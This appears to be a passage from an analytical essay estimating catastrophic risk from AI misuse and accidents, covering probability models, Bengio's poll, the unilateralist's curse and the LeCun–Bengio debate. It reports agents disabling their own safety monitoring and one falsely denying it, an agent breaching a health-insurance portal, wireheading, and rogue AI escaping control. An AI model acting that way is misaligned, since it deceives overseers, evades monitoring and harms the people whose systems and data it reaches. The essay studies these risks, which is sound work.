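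Attempts can multiply quickly once violent groups find a tool that works for them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports 5 drone attacks by Mexican cartels in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. People taught one another, and AI played no part. An attempt rate estimated from the 2020 figure would have been too low by a factor of about 20 for 2021.

### What ChaosGPT shows about willingness

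ChaosGPT is the case people usually cite as proof that someone will try to make AI destroy humanity. In April 2023, its anonymous user gave Auto-GPT five goals, including destroying humanity, global dominance and immortality. The agent settled on the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and tried to recruit a second AI agent to help with weapons research, but that agent refused.

This is weak evidence about malice. The user could see that the agent had no means of getting a bomb, and someone who gives an order as a joke might not give it if the agent could carry it out.

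ChaosGPT is more useful as evidence about effort. Kaczynski spent years building bombs by hand, and Aum Shinrikyo built a chemical plant, but the person behind ChaosGPT only had to install a program and type a few lines. Having to build bombs or a chemical plant deters nearly everybody whose motive is weak, including pranksters and the people in Bostrom's thought experiment who want to see what would happen. If a capable agent needed only an instruction, those people would count too, and p, the probability that any one actor causes the harm, would depend on how many users believe that the agent will fail.

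### Carelessness at well-run organisations

Careless actors don't need a motive, so the objection about incompetent villains doesn't apply to them. The evidence about them is also more direct. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

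Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by 16 October, most of them from May or June. A few days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

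OpenAI has a large budget, a safety staff and strong commercial reasons to avoid such headlines. If its agents still do harm that nobody intended, smaller organisations with the same technology will probably have accidents too. This strongly supports the claim that carelessness will produce *incidents*, but we can't estimate p from it, because none of these incidents came close to catastrophe and nobody outside the company knows how many agent runs they came from. Bengio concedes in his post that we don't know how severe the harm from a misaligned system would be.

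Bengio describes wireheading, in which an AI learns to cheat to obtain its reward, as one way a small error could become a large one. The AI may then prioritize getting its reward over everything else it was told, including rules against harming people. He compares this to drug addiction, where a pleasure that evolved to keep an animal alive can lead to its death. Whether such a system would do catastrophic damage depends on its abilities and access, so the danger grows as agents become more capable, even if the error rate stays the same.

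The chance of an accident also depends on how much an actor uses AI. A company that runs millions of agents has more opportunities for a serious failure than a hobbyist who runs one, and may be more likely to cause one even if it takes far more care with each agent. The hobbyist is more likely to run an agent without monitoring, in which case an accident may leave no record.

Competition makes companies more careless. Amodei reports that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and he fears that rivals will drop theirs to save money. Bengio points out that companies sometimes pollute and pay the fine because it is cheaper than obeying the law. Amodei warns that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best ones have excellent practices, though he does not think disaster is the default outcome.

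### People who would free an AI on principle

Some people would give everybody access to a powerful AI, even without wishing anyone harm, because they think nobody should control it alone. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on a public forum, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. The leaker's motive is unclear, and the model was too weak to be dangerous, but one person with access was enough to leak it. A developer that publishes its weights on principle also makes them available to everyone. If several developers could publish the weights of a powerful model, whether one becomes public depends on the least worried developer (the unilateralist's curse).

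Others welcome the prospect of AI succeeding humanity, and a 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues collects statements to this effect from prominent people in the field. Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, has argued that people should not resist succession by AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that humans will not remain the crown of creation, and that this is all right. Elon Musk says that the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds.

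None of these statements is a plan to hurt anyone, and approving of a distant future is very different from releasing a dangerous system today. The evidence that some people actively want extinction is even weaker. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends to kill: nobody, states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. In its scenario for individuals, people commit atrocities in simulated worlds for entertainment, joking about the destruction of humanity becomes normal, and some people come to want it seriously.

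Critch and Tsimerman support this by observing that numerous groups have openly called for human extinction. But their example is the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which asks people to stop having children, and they exclude extinction through falling birth rates from their study.

I would be wrong to treat the ideological route as negligible, however, for one reason that has nothing to do with numbers.

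Amodei's negative correlation between motive and ability does not hold for rogue AI. People with strong views about the future of AI often build it, and some work where the weights are stored. The group is small, but its members may already have the skill and access that a violent loner lacks, and screening customers would not stop them.

### Profiles and predictions

Developers are often vague about whom they are guarding against. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that some describe an attacker in detail, while others mention only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors. Magic, a coding company, specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax largely haven't published such descriptions,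 although they can't correct a mistake after release.

Zhang's remedy, from June 2026, is a taxonomy that describes an attacker by six attributes, each divided into tiers:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts for existing tools | Makes breakthroughs in AI |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more |
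| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

A profile consists of one tier from each row. A small cell of home-grown extremists might have little money or equipment but a lot of knowledge and patience. With a profile like this, a developer can test whether its model would help that cell, and two laboratories can check whether they have the same attacker in mind.

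All six attributes concern capacity, so the taxonomy can improve estimates of N and of how often attempts succeed, but it doesn't cover how many people with a given profile want to attack. Time horizon is the attribute closest to motive, since it would separate an impulsive attacker from one who could persist with months of laboratory work.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Stephen Casper, Juelich and others, starts with an imagined attack rather than with who might carry it out. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work out what could have caused it. The paper examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about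 how the first such attack may occur.

Falsifiable predictions are better than general warnings. But predictions about *how* the first attack will happen don't determine how likely an attack is in a given year, and they may remain untested if no attack comes.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

No catastrophe of this kind has ever happened, but we can infer little from that if p, the chance that a capable actor causes one in a given year, is small. If M is the number of capable actors multiplied by the number of years each has been capable, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is about e^(−pM), which falls to 5% when pM is 3. So after a period without a catastrophe, we can be fairly confident only that p is below 3/M.

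Suppose that for 30 years, 1,000 people have been able to cause some catastrophe and none has. M is 30,000 person-years, so p is probably below one in 10,000 per year. The true value could be just under that or a thousand times smaller, and we can't tell which from the record.

Data on failed attempts would help with this estimate, since failures are more common than successes, but many stay hidden. When Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax, neighbours complained about a smell, but nobody recognised it as an attack at the time. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months late. Companies that run closed models can search their logs for people who asked for help with a weapon, but they have no logs from people who run open-weight models at home.

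The historical record also covers people who lacked these tools. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They add that analysts can't assign probabilities to harms they haven't thought of, and propose systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios before quantifying them. This may reveal routes to harm that analysts have missed, but the probabilities would still rest largely on judgement.

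When a new model greatly increases the number of capable actors, only the record since its release is useful for estimating the risk. By the same calculation, one year without a catastrophe after the release rules out, with 95% confidence, only an average rate above three a year.

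## Combining the number of actors with the chance for each

A single actor with a one in a million chance per year of triggering a catastrophe is not much of a worry, but ten million such actors would make a catastrophe nearly certain within a year. The simple formula that combines N and p assumes that the actors are independent, and the result can be very different if they are not.

### The chance of at least one

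It is easiest to start with the chance that nothing happens. One capable actor gets through a year without triggering the catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the actors are independent, so that what one does tells us nothing about what the others will do, two of them both get through with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all N get through with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one triggers the catastrophe is therefore:

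1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Np), so only the product Np matters. Np is the number of triggers to expect in a year. With p at one in a million:

| Capable actors (N) | Expected triggers per year (Np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

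When Np, the number of actors times the chance for each, is far below 1, the risk is roughly Np, so doubling the number of actors roughly doubles the risk. When Np is above 1, the risk levels off because it can't exceed 100%.

The chance that at least one actor acts can't be greater than Np, the sum of their separate chances, however the actors influence one another. A tiny Np is therefore reassuring even if the actors aren't independent, as long as the value of p is right.

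Biosafety researchers already use this formula and estimate p from accident records. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, started from four undetected or unreported infections of American laboratory workers between 2004 and 2010. Registered laboratories worked for 2,044 laboratory-years in that period, so p is about 0.2% per laboratory per year. If ten laboratories studied contagious bird flu for ten years, the chance of at least one escape would be 18%.

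The result is only as accurate as the estimate of p. An early government assessment of a planned facility in Kansas implied 2.4% per year, which raises Klotz and Sylvester's result from 18% to 91%. The government later cut its estimate of the chance over the facility's 50-year life from 70% to 0.11%. Reviewers at the National Research Council called the new figure overly optimistic, partly because of how the government had treated dependencies between failures.

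### How long a civilization would last

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, extended the formula over time. He is a physician, and he wanted to know how long a civilization survives once many of its members can end it. He writes E and P for N and p. Each further year multiplies the chance of survival by (1 − p)^N again, so the chance of surviving y years is:

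(1 − p)^(Ny)

Setting this to one half and solving for y gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(Np), where 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded.

To estimate N, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. Suppose somebody discovers a genetic method of ending civilization that all 180,000 could use. If p is 10⁻⁷ per year, the median survival time is 0.7/(180,000 × 10⁻⁷), or about 39 years. If p is 10⁻⁸, it is about 390 years.

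The median of 39 years is the time it takes for the risk to reach 50%, and the risk reaches lower levels much sooner. Reaching a 50% risk takes 13.5 times as long as reaching 5%, and about 70 times as long as reaching 1%. In this example, the risk reaches 1% in seven months and 5% in just under three years. Sotos recommends planning around these earlier dates, because a defence may take longer than that to develop.

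He also corrects for growth in N. If the number of capable actors rises by 2% a year, the median of 39 years falls to 29 and the median of 390 years falls to 109. For an AI capability, N is more likely to jump when someone publishes a model's weights than to grow smoothly, so a steady growth rate is a poor fit, though better than a constant N.

The 180,000 people have the skill but may lack the other requirements. Sotos wants N to count only fully capable actors, so he puts it at about 2 for nuclear weapons (the leaders of the United States and Russia), even though bomb designs are comparatively well known. He also accepts that far fewer than 180,000 people engineer organisms. His count is better read as the pool from which capable actors could come if a new tool supplied everything else.

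His values of p aren't based on any measurements. He calls them optimistic and concludes that human civilization has a median of decades to centuries left. But the historical record doesn't rule out a p of 10⁻¹⁰, which would give a median of 39,000 years. The model also assumes that every trigger succeeds and that near misses change nobody's behaviour, although a failed attempt to end civilization would surely make governments tighten access.

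### Bengio's poll

Sotos assumes that the dangerous technology exists and that nothing stops it. Bengio's version allows for doubt about both. The FAQ's questions about malice and carelessness are part of a poll that Bengio published on 24 June 2023. He asks experts how likely they think each of four statements is to be true, assuming that society does not change its structure or regulation in any relevant way.

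- **A.** Within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B.** If A is true, someone on Earth will intentionally give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if the AI achieved it.
- **C.** If A is true, someone on Earth will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D.** Even if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

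With PA, PB, PC and PD as the probabilities, the risk of catastrophe is approximately:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle term applies the at-least-one formula to malice and carelessness instead of to individual actors. With invented values of 50% for A, 30% for B, 40% for C and 60% for D, the middle term is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.58 × (1 − 0.6), or about 12%.

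AI researchers half-jokingly call an overall estimate like this a p(doom), as ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) explained. Bengio told the broadcaster that his was around 20%, in an interview quoted on *P(Doom)*, a prediction-market page. His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a chance of more than 50% that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity. If he used his own formula, he must have given existing defences between a 20% and a 60% chance of working. With the other inputs fixed, moving from one end of that range to the other would halve or double the result.

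Because statement B is about "someone on Earth", PB is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of actors and p is each actor's chance of acting maliciously over the period. Two experts can therefore both put B at 30% while one assumes a hundred dangerous actors and the other a million, but they should disagree strongly about whether limiting access would help.

Bengio advises people who are unsure of the four probabilities to average the whole product over the possible values, rather than multiply the averages. Suppose two experts both give 50% for A. One puts the middle term at 90% and the chance that defences fail at 90%, and the other puts both at 10%. Averaging their two products gives a risk of 20.5%, while multiplying their average answers gives only 12.5%, because it ignores that the expert who expects an attack also expects it to succeed.

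### Whether a thousandfold cut in access cuts the risk a thousandfold

Just after the formula, Bengio says that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost the same factor. This is true only if that probability was fairly low to begin with.

With p at one in a million, cutting the number of capable actors from 100,000 to 100 reduces the yearly risk from 9.5% to 0.01%, or about 950-fold. Going from 10 million to 10,000 is also a thousandfold cut, but the risk falls only about 100-fold, from 99.995% to 1%. Most of that cut in N lowers the expected number of triggers from ten to about one, and catastrophe remains likely throughout that range.

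The length of the period matters for the same reason. Over 50 years, cutting the number of actors from 100,000 to 100 reduces the risk from 99% to 0.5%, about 200-fold. So Bengio's remark is less accurate for a decade or a century than for a single year. Small restrictions do very little when the risk is close to 100%. In a world like "easy nukes", with ten triggers expected per year, removing half of the people who would use the bomb lowers the yearly risk from 99.995% to 99.3%.

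All of this assumes that the restriction removes actors at random. The risk depends on the sum of everyone's p, so a rule that law-abiding users follow and criminals evade could cut N a thousandfold and leave most of that sum in place. If ten of the 100,000 actors account for nearly all the risk, and one of those ten is among the 100 who keep access, the risk falls only about tenfold. A licensing system that reliably kept out those ten would reduce the risk more than a random thousandfold cut, and nearly everyone else could keep access.

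### When nobody knows p

Multiplying (1 − p) by itself N times assumes that the actors' outcomes are independent. But much of the uncertainty about p concerns facts that are the same for every actor, such as whether a common method of training AI agents tends to produce agents that escape control. If it does, every developer who uses that method is in danger at once.

Suppose that 100,000 actors all have the same p, which is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸. If it is 10⁻⁴, we should expect ten triggers a year, and the chance of getting through the year without one is about 0.005%. If it is 10⁻⁸, the chance is 99.9%. The overall chance is the average of the two, about 50%. Using the average p, about 5 × 10⁻⁵, in the formula instead gives 0.7%, which is too low by a factor of more than 70.

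Sotos writes that the error goes the other way, because any spread of p around its mean lowers survival, so his short survival times are a civilization's best case. He is right if the spread consists of differences between actors. If half of the 100,000 actors have a p of 10⁻⁴ and the other half 10⁻⁸, there are definitely 50,000 dangerous actors, and survival is 0.7%, slightly lower than if every actor had the average p.

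Differences between actors matter a lot only when a few of them are extremely dangerous. Sotos gives the example of someone who acquires the skills specifically to end civilization and so has a p of 1. If that person is one of 100,000 actors and the rest are harmless, the average p is 10⁻⁵, and the formula gives a 37% chance of surviving the year when the true chance is zero.

His statement is wrong for shared uncertainty. As p rises from zero, the chance of survival falls steeply at first and then levels off near zero. A p far above the average therefore reduces that chance only slightly more than the average p does, while a p far below the average makes survival almost certain. As a result, the average chance of survival across the possible values of p is higher than the chance at the average p.

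Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, found the same mistake in arguments about alien life, where stars take the place of actors. Their toy example multiplies nine unknown factors to get the chance that intelligent life arises at a star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion, and the probability that a galaxy of 100 billion stars has no intelligent life is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy had no intelligent life 21% of the time.

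Shared uncertainty about p can easily be as large as in these examples. *Gain-of-Function Research* describes two estimates of the risk that experiments on dangerous viruses will start a pandemic. One was between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year. The other started from the same accident data but allowed for special safety precautions, and came to one pandemic every 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million, and neither side would believe their average.

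For AI, carelessness probably involves more shared uncertainty than malice does, because developers copy one another's methods and thousands of users may run the same open-weight model, with the same flaws. Malicious people vary more, but nobody knows what fraction of them would act, and that uncertainty is shared too. They also imitate one another, so their attempts cluster and more years pass without any.

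The 50% should not be comforting, because it stands for an even chance that disaster is nearly certain. This is very different from an ordinary gamble at even odds, because research could reveal which case we are in. A single published probability does not show this difference. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, while the public understands it like a one in ten chance of a plane crashing.

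Shared uncertainty also changes how much a restriction helps. In the example, reducing N from 100,000 to 10,000 raises the chance of survival from 50% to 68%. Calculating with the average p gives a much larger improvement, from 0.7% to 61%. Where Np is small even in the bad case, the two methods give nearly the same result. With 100 actors, both give a yearly risk of about 0.5%, so there is no need to settle the question of independence before judging a capability that very few people can use.

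Quiet years provide some of the missing information. After one quiet year with 100,000 actors, the high value of p is almost ruled out, and the chance of surviving the next year is 99.9%. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* credits Sozou with the general result that when a hazard rate is unknown, the chance of survival is a weighted average over the possible rates. If those rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), instead of the e^(−kt) for a rate known to be k. With a mean of 2% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 33% instead of 14%. If a much more capable AI model became available, though, the evidence from quiet years would have to be gathered again from the start.

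### One defence against many attempts

The same arithmetic applies to defences. A defence that stops 99% of attempts has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of stopping 100 independent attempts in a row, and less than a 1% chance of stopping 500. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 100, it would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts.

This makes statement D in Bengio's poll harder to answer than it looks, because PD is the chance that defences protect us from every attempt that B and C lead to, however many there are. An expert who would give 99% for one rogue AI should give far less if a hundred different people are likely to try.

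Attempts at the same target are rarely independent, though. If the 1% is the chance that the defence has a hole any attacker can use, the defence has a 99% chance of stopping all 100. If each attacker tries something new or learns from the last one's failure, 37% may be too high an estimate of that chance. Defenders also learn from the failed attempts they notice.

### Developers who mean well and misjudge

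The formula applies even when no one is malicious or careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, applied it to people who all want the best for everybody but disagree about what that is. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the group. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who introduced European rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not. He expected that a few rabbits would do little harm.

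Suppose that ten developers could each publish the weights of a model that is too dangerous to release. Each studies the question honestly and independently, and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the release is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If publication gives the capability to 100,000 actors, and p is one in a million per year for each of them, there is a 40% chance of creating a yearly risk of about 9.5%.

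In the paper's model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful by one standard deviation of that error, each person has a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is then about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

The chance falls quickly as the harm gets more obvious. If the harm is three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of ten people goes ahead is only about 1%. The curse is therefore mainly a problem for releases that are moderately bad, or whose danger is hard to estimate. The danger of a catastrophic AI model could still be hard to estimate, given how widely the estimates for virus research varied.

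Bostrom and colleagues assume that people's errors are independent. AI developers use many of the same tests and read the same research, so their errors probably overlap, which would make the chance that at least one of ten developers publishes lower than 40%. If all ten relied on a single flawed test, the chance would be 5%, but all ten would publish if that test gave the wrong answer.

The paper's remedy is a principle of conformity, under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. Sharing evidence is the obvious first step, but it may not end the disagreement, and the evidence may be dangerous to share. A person can also allow for the curse privately by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favour. In one version of the model, a group of four does best if each member acts only when their own estimate is at least one standard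 deviation above zero.

Voting is simpler and much more effective. If the ten developers publish only when a majority is in favour, at least six of them must make the same mistake for a wrong decision to publish. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is about three in a million.

One objection is that, historically, refusing to conform seems to have done more good than harm. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than harmful ones. They add that past societies often suppressed independent action too much, so the curse may have brought them closer to the right amount, and that this correction is no longer necessary in modern science, which rewards originality.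 Their reply is plausible for science in general and more convincing for model weights, since a developer who waits can still release the weights later but can't take them back once they are out.

The principle constrains only the developers who accept it. If nine of the ten developers abide by the vote and the tenth publishes whenever it judges a release safe, the chance of a bad release is 5%, thousands of times higher than if all ten abided by the vote.

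## Checking whether one success would be enough

Even if some capable actor is almost certain to launch an attack or lose control of an AI, a catastrophe follows only if that one event grows to catastrophic size (premise 4) and nobody stops it in time (premise 5). The argument depends on both of these premises, and they have the least evidence behind them.

### Ease against destructiveness

Bostrom defines the devastation of civilization as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people. The September 11 attacks killed about 3,000, so an attack would have to be roughly 400,000 times as deadly to kill that many.

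A technology can reach this threshold through one enormous act or through many smaller ones. The more destructive a single act is, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilization. Bostrom illustrates this with variations on "easy nukes". In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks this might not threaten civilization, since most cities could survive, although a well-resourced terrorist group would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team spends a year making a biological agent that can kill billions after release at a single point. He expects civilization would probably end within a few years.

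If each small bomb kills 100,000 people, killing 1.2 billion would take about 12,000 bombs, which is a year's work for 60,000 people, while bio-doom takes five people. The economic half of the threshold might be met much sooner if people fled the cities and trade stopped.

One actor would be enough only in the "bio-doom" scenario. In the "easy nukes" scenario, anyone could make a hydrogen bomb, but one person would struggle to get hundreds of them into hundreds of cities before the police noticed, so it would take hundreds of separate bombers.

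The at-least-one formula gives the risk of catastrophe only when one success is enough. Suppose devastation requires destroying 240 cities and we expect 50 attacks. At least one attack is practically certain, but devastation is very unlikely unless the attackers work together or copy one another. Governments could also react after the first attack, though Bostrom warns that this attack would advertise the method to imitators.

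A small group can most easily cause enormous harm with something that spreads by itself, such as a pathogen, a computer worm or an AI that copies itself. If the number of infections doubles at each step, one case becomes about a billion after 30 steps. Starting with ten releases instead of one would shorten this by only three or four steps, so extra attackers make little difference and the outcome depends on whether defenders can stop the doubling.

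One accident could also be enough. Before the first atomic test in 1945, American scientists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. In 1954 they calculated that the Castle Bravo test would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

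### Whether small groups are becoming more destructive

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a 2018 blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson had yet to see anyone show a data series in which guns, germs, planes or hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though many people in technology believe in this trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of weapon lethality and found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. The AK-47 rifle and the nuclear bomb were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

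Kelly's version is too strong, since one airline pilot can kill hundreds of people by crashing a plane. But Hanson is right that anyone who claims a trend should be able to show it. He also warns against basing policy on extreme cases, because for every unlikely disaster that would justify more government there may be another that would justify less.

The lack of a trend is weaker evidence against a sudden break. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer in the Second World War, who predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off and said he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Leahy did have experience with explosives, but only with chemical ones.

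Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" are simple, easily executed instructions that could end humanity or do catastrophic damage. To show that a world could contain one without anybody suspecting it, he imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is unknown there because carbon dioxide usually smothers it. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so a chemist who made a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations to check whether this would work.

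He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. He used to think that the laws of physics and the level of technology settled whether a recipe for ruin exists, but he now thinks it also depends on the surroundings. For example, a virus is less dangerous where people are immune, and fire is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. Whether premise 4 is true of a capability can therefore change from one decade to the next.

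### "My good AI against your bad AI"

The main objection to both premises is that humans would have other AIs to help them against a rogue one. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, described this in a January 2024 interview with TIME as "my good AI against your bad AI". He argued that if somebody builds a badly behaved AI, by mistake or on purpose, smarter good AIs will take it down, as police and armies do with violent people. He wanted developers to share the technology as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind".

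The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have that monopoly by law. His example shows that a society can survive without disarming everyone, but not that it could survive if one of those weapons could kill a billion people. Police also do much of their work by catching offenders after a crime, which would be no use after a biological catastrophe.

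LeCun has not softened his position. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported it in October, by which time he had left Meta and was running his own company, AMI Labs. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), he blamed the year's incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments for testing software. He may be right about the cause, but careless containment is one of the routes Bengio worries about, and a smaller developer's sandbox may be less secure.

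Another version of the objection doesn't depend on LeCun's optimism. Bengio's 2023 post moves from "someone could build a superhuman rogue AI" to disaster, but leaves out that others will probably have systems of similar ability by the time one person can build such an AI. The rogue AI would then have to defeat both humanity and those systems, which together would start with far more computers, money and legal authority. Under a related idea that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, aligned AIs can copy whatever strategy a misaligned AI would use, so the side with more resources should usually keep its advantage.

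This version can still fail in several ways. If alignment is hard enough, nobody will have a powerful AI they can trust with their defence. Careful developers may hold their systems back while a reckless one does not. Attack may also need less ability than defence. For example, if AI can design a devastating weapon in 2028 but can't design the countermeasure until 2030, having more good AIs in 2029 won't help much.

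Defending AIs also need permission to act. If people insist on approving each step, the defending AIs may lose to a rogue AI that acts without waiting for approval. A government that responded to a rogue AI by shutting down every large AI system might disable its best defenses while a copy of the rogue AI kept running on a few overlooked machines.

### Bengio's replies

In the FAQ, Bengio concedes that safe AIs would help against a rogue one, but he thinks defenders would probably first need safe and aligned AI, along with far more research on using it for tasks such as detecting pathogens and improving cybersecurity. He doubts that today's cyberdefences would hold, because their designers expected a single piece of code carefully written by a person, not a great variety of programs launched all at once by an AI.

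A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio rejects the idea that good AIs must win because most people are good. He argues that an AI with a well-meaning owner may still behave badly, and that a rogue minority could win by choosing the kind of attack that most favours the attacker. His main example is a biological weapon, which an attacker can develop in secret and release everywhere at once while defenders are still looking for a cure.

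He adds that armies have rarely used biological weapons because they may harm the side that uses them, but this risk would not deter an AI trying to eliminate humanity. Biological weapons therefore seem more dangerous in a loss-of-control scenario than in the hands of malicious people, although the risk would not deter a suicidal cult either.

His other reply is that the sudden jump he worries about most would leave one system far ahead. An AI that matched the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies working without rest, and he thinks those copies might get from human-level AI to superintelligence within months. In the FAQ, he compares the people in charge of such a system to people holding dynamite, and he wants a committee to decide what to ask it.

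### What each side assumes about speed

The advantage a lead gives depends on how fast AI is improving. If ability, by some measure, doubles every year, a rogue system three months ahead of the best defender is about 19% more capable. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the system eight times as capable. LeCun's argument needs something like the slower rate, with enough warning for defenders to stay ahead. Bengio's sudden jump is closer to the faster rate.

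LeCun told TIME that nobody will turn on a gigantic computer one day and see it take over the world the next minute. This is plausible, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion, because a rise over several months could also be too fast for governments. One commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, a post about LeCun's 2023 debate with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, agreed with him that extremely sudden takeoffs are very unlikely, but gave takeoffs that last months a probability above 10%. The commenter thought the important disagreement for technical experts was how much warning people would get.

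Bengio's reply is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the single-actor argument. A sudden jump puts one developer ahead, so N is about one at that point. By the time many actors have the capability, as premise 2 requires, the best-resourced defenders will usually have it too, or something better. An AI built on an open-weight model several months behind the frontier is unlikely to overpower all the others, unless someone finds a cheap way to make downloaded models suddenly much more capable.

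The fear that one AI will outclass the rest applies mainly to frontier developers. If a million people can download a model, the fear depends on there being harms that an attacker can cause even when the defender's AI is at least as good.

### The balance in three domains

Whether such harms exist depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easily a capability causes harm compared with how easily the same technology prevents it. AI has no single offence-defence balance. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to military studies, where it compares what each side must invest to win.

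**Software flaws.** An attacker needs to find only one critical flaw, while a defender who wants complete security has to find and fix them all. But the October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that an attack usually takes several steps, and the defender may notice any of them. If an attack has ten steps and each has an independent 20% chance of setting off an alarm, only about 11% of attacks go unnoticed. An alarm helps only if someone reacts in time, though, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of "flash attacks", in which AI compromises a system within minutes, before human defenders can respond.

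Defenders have the same tools. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military research agency, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, leaving about four in ten open.

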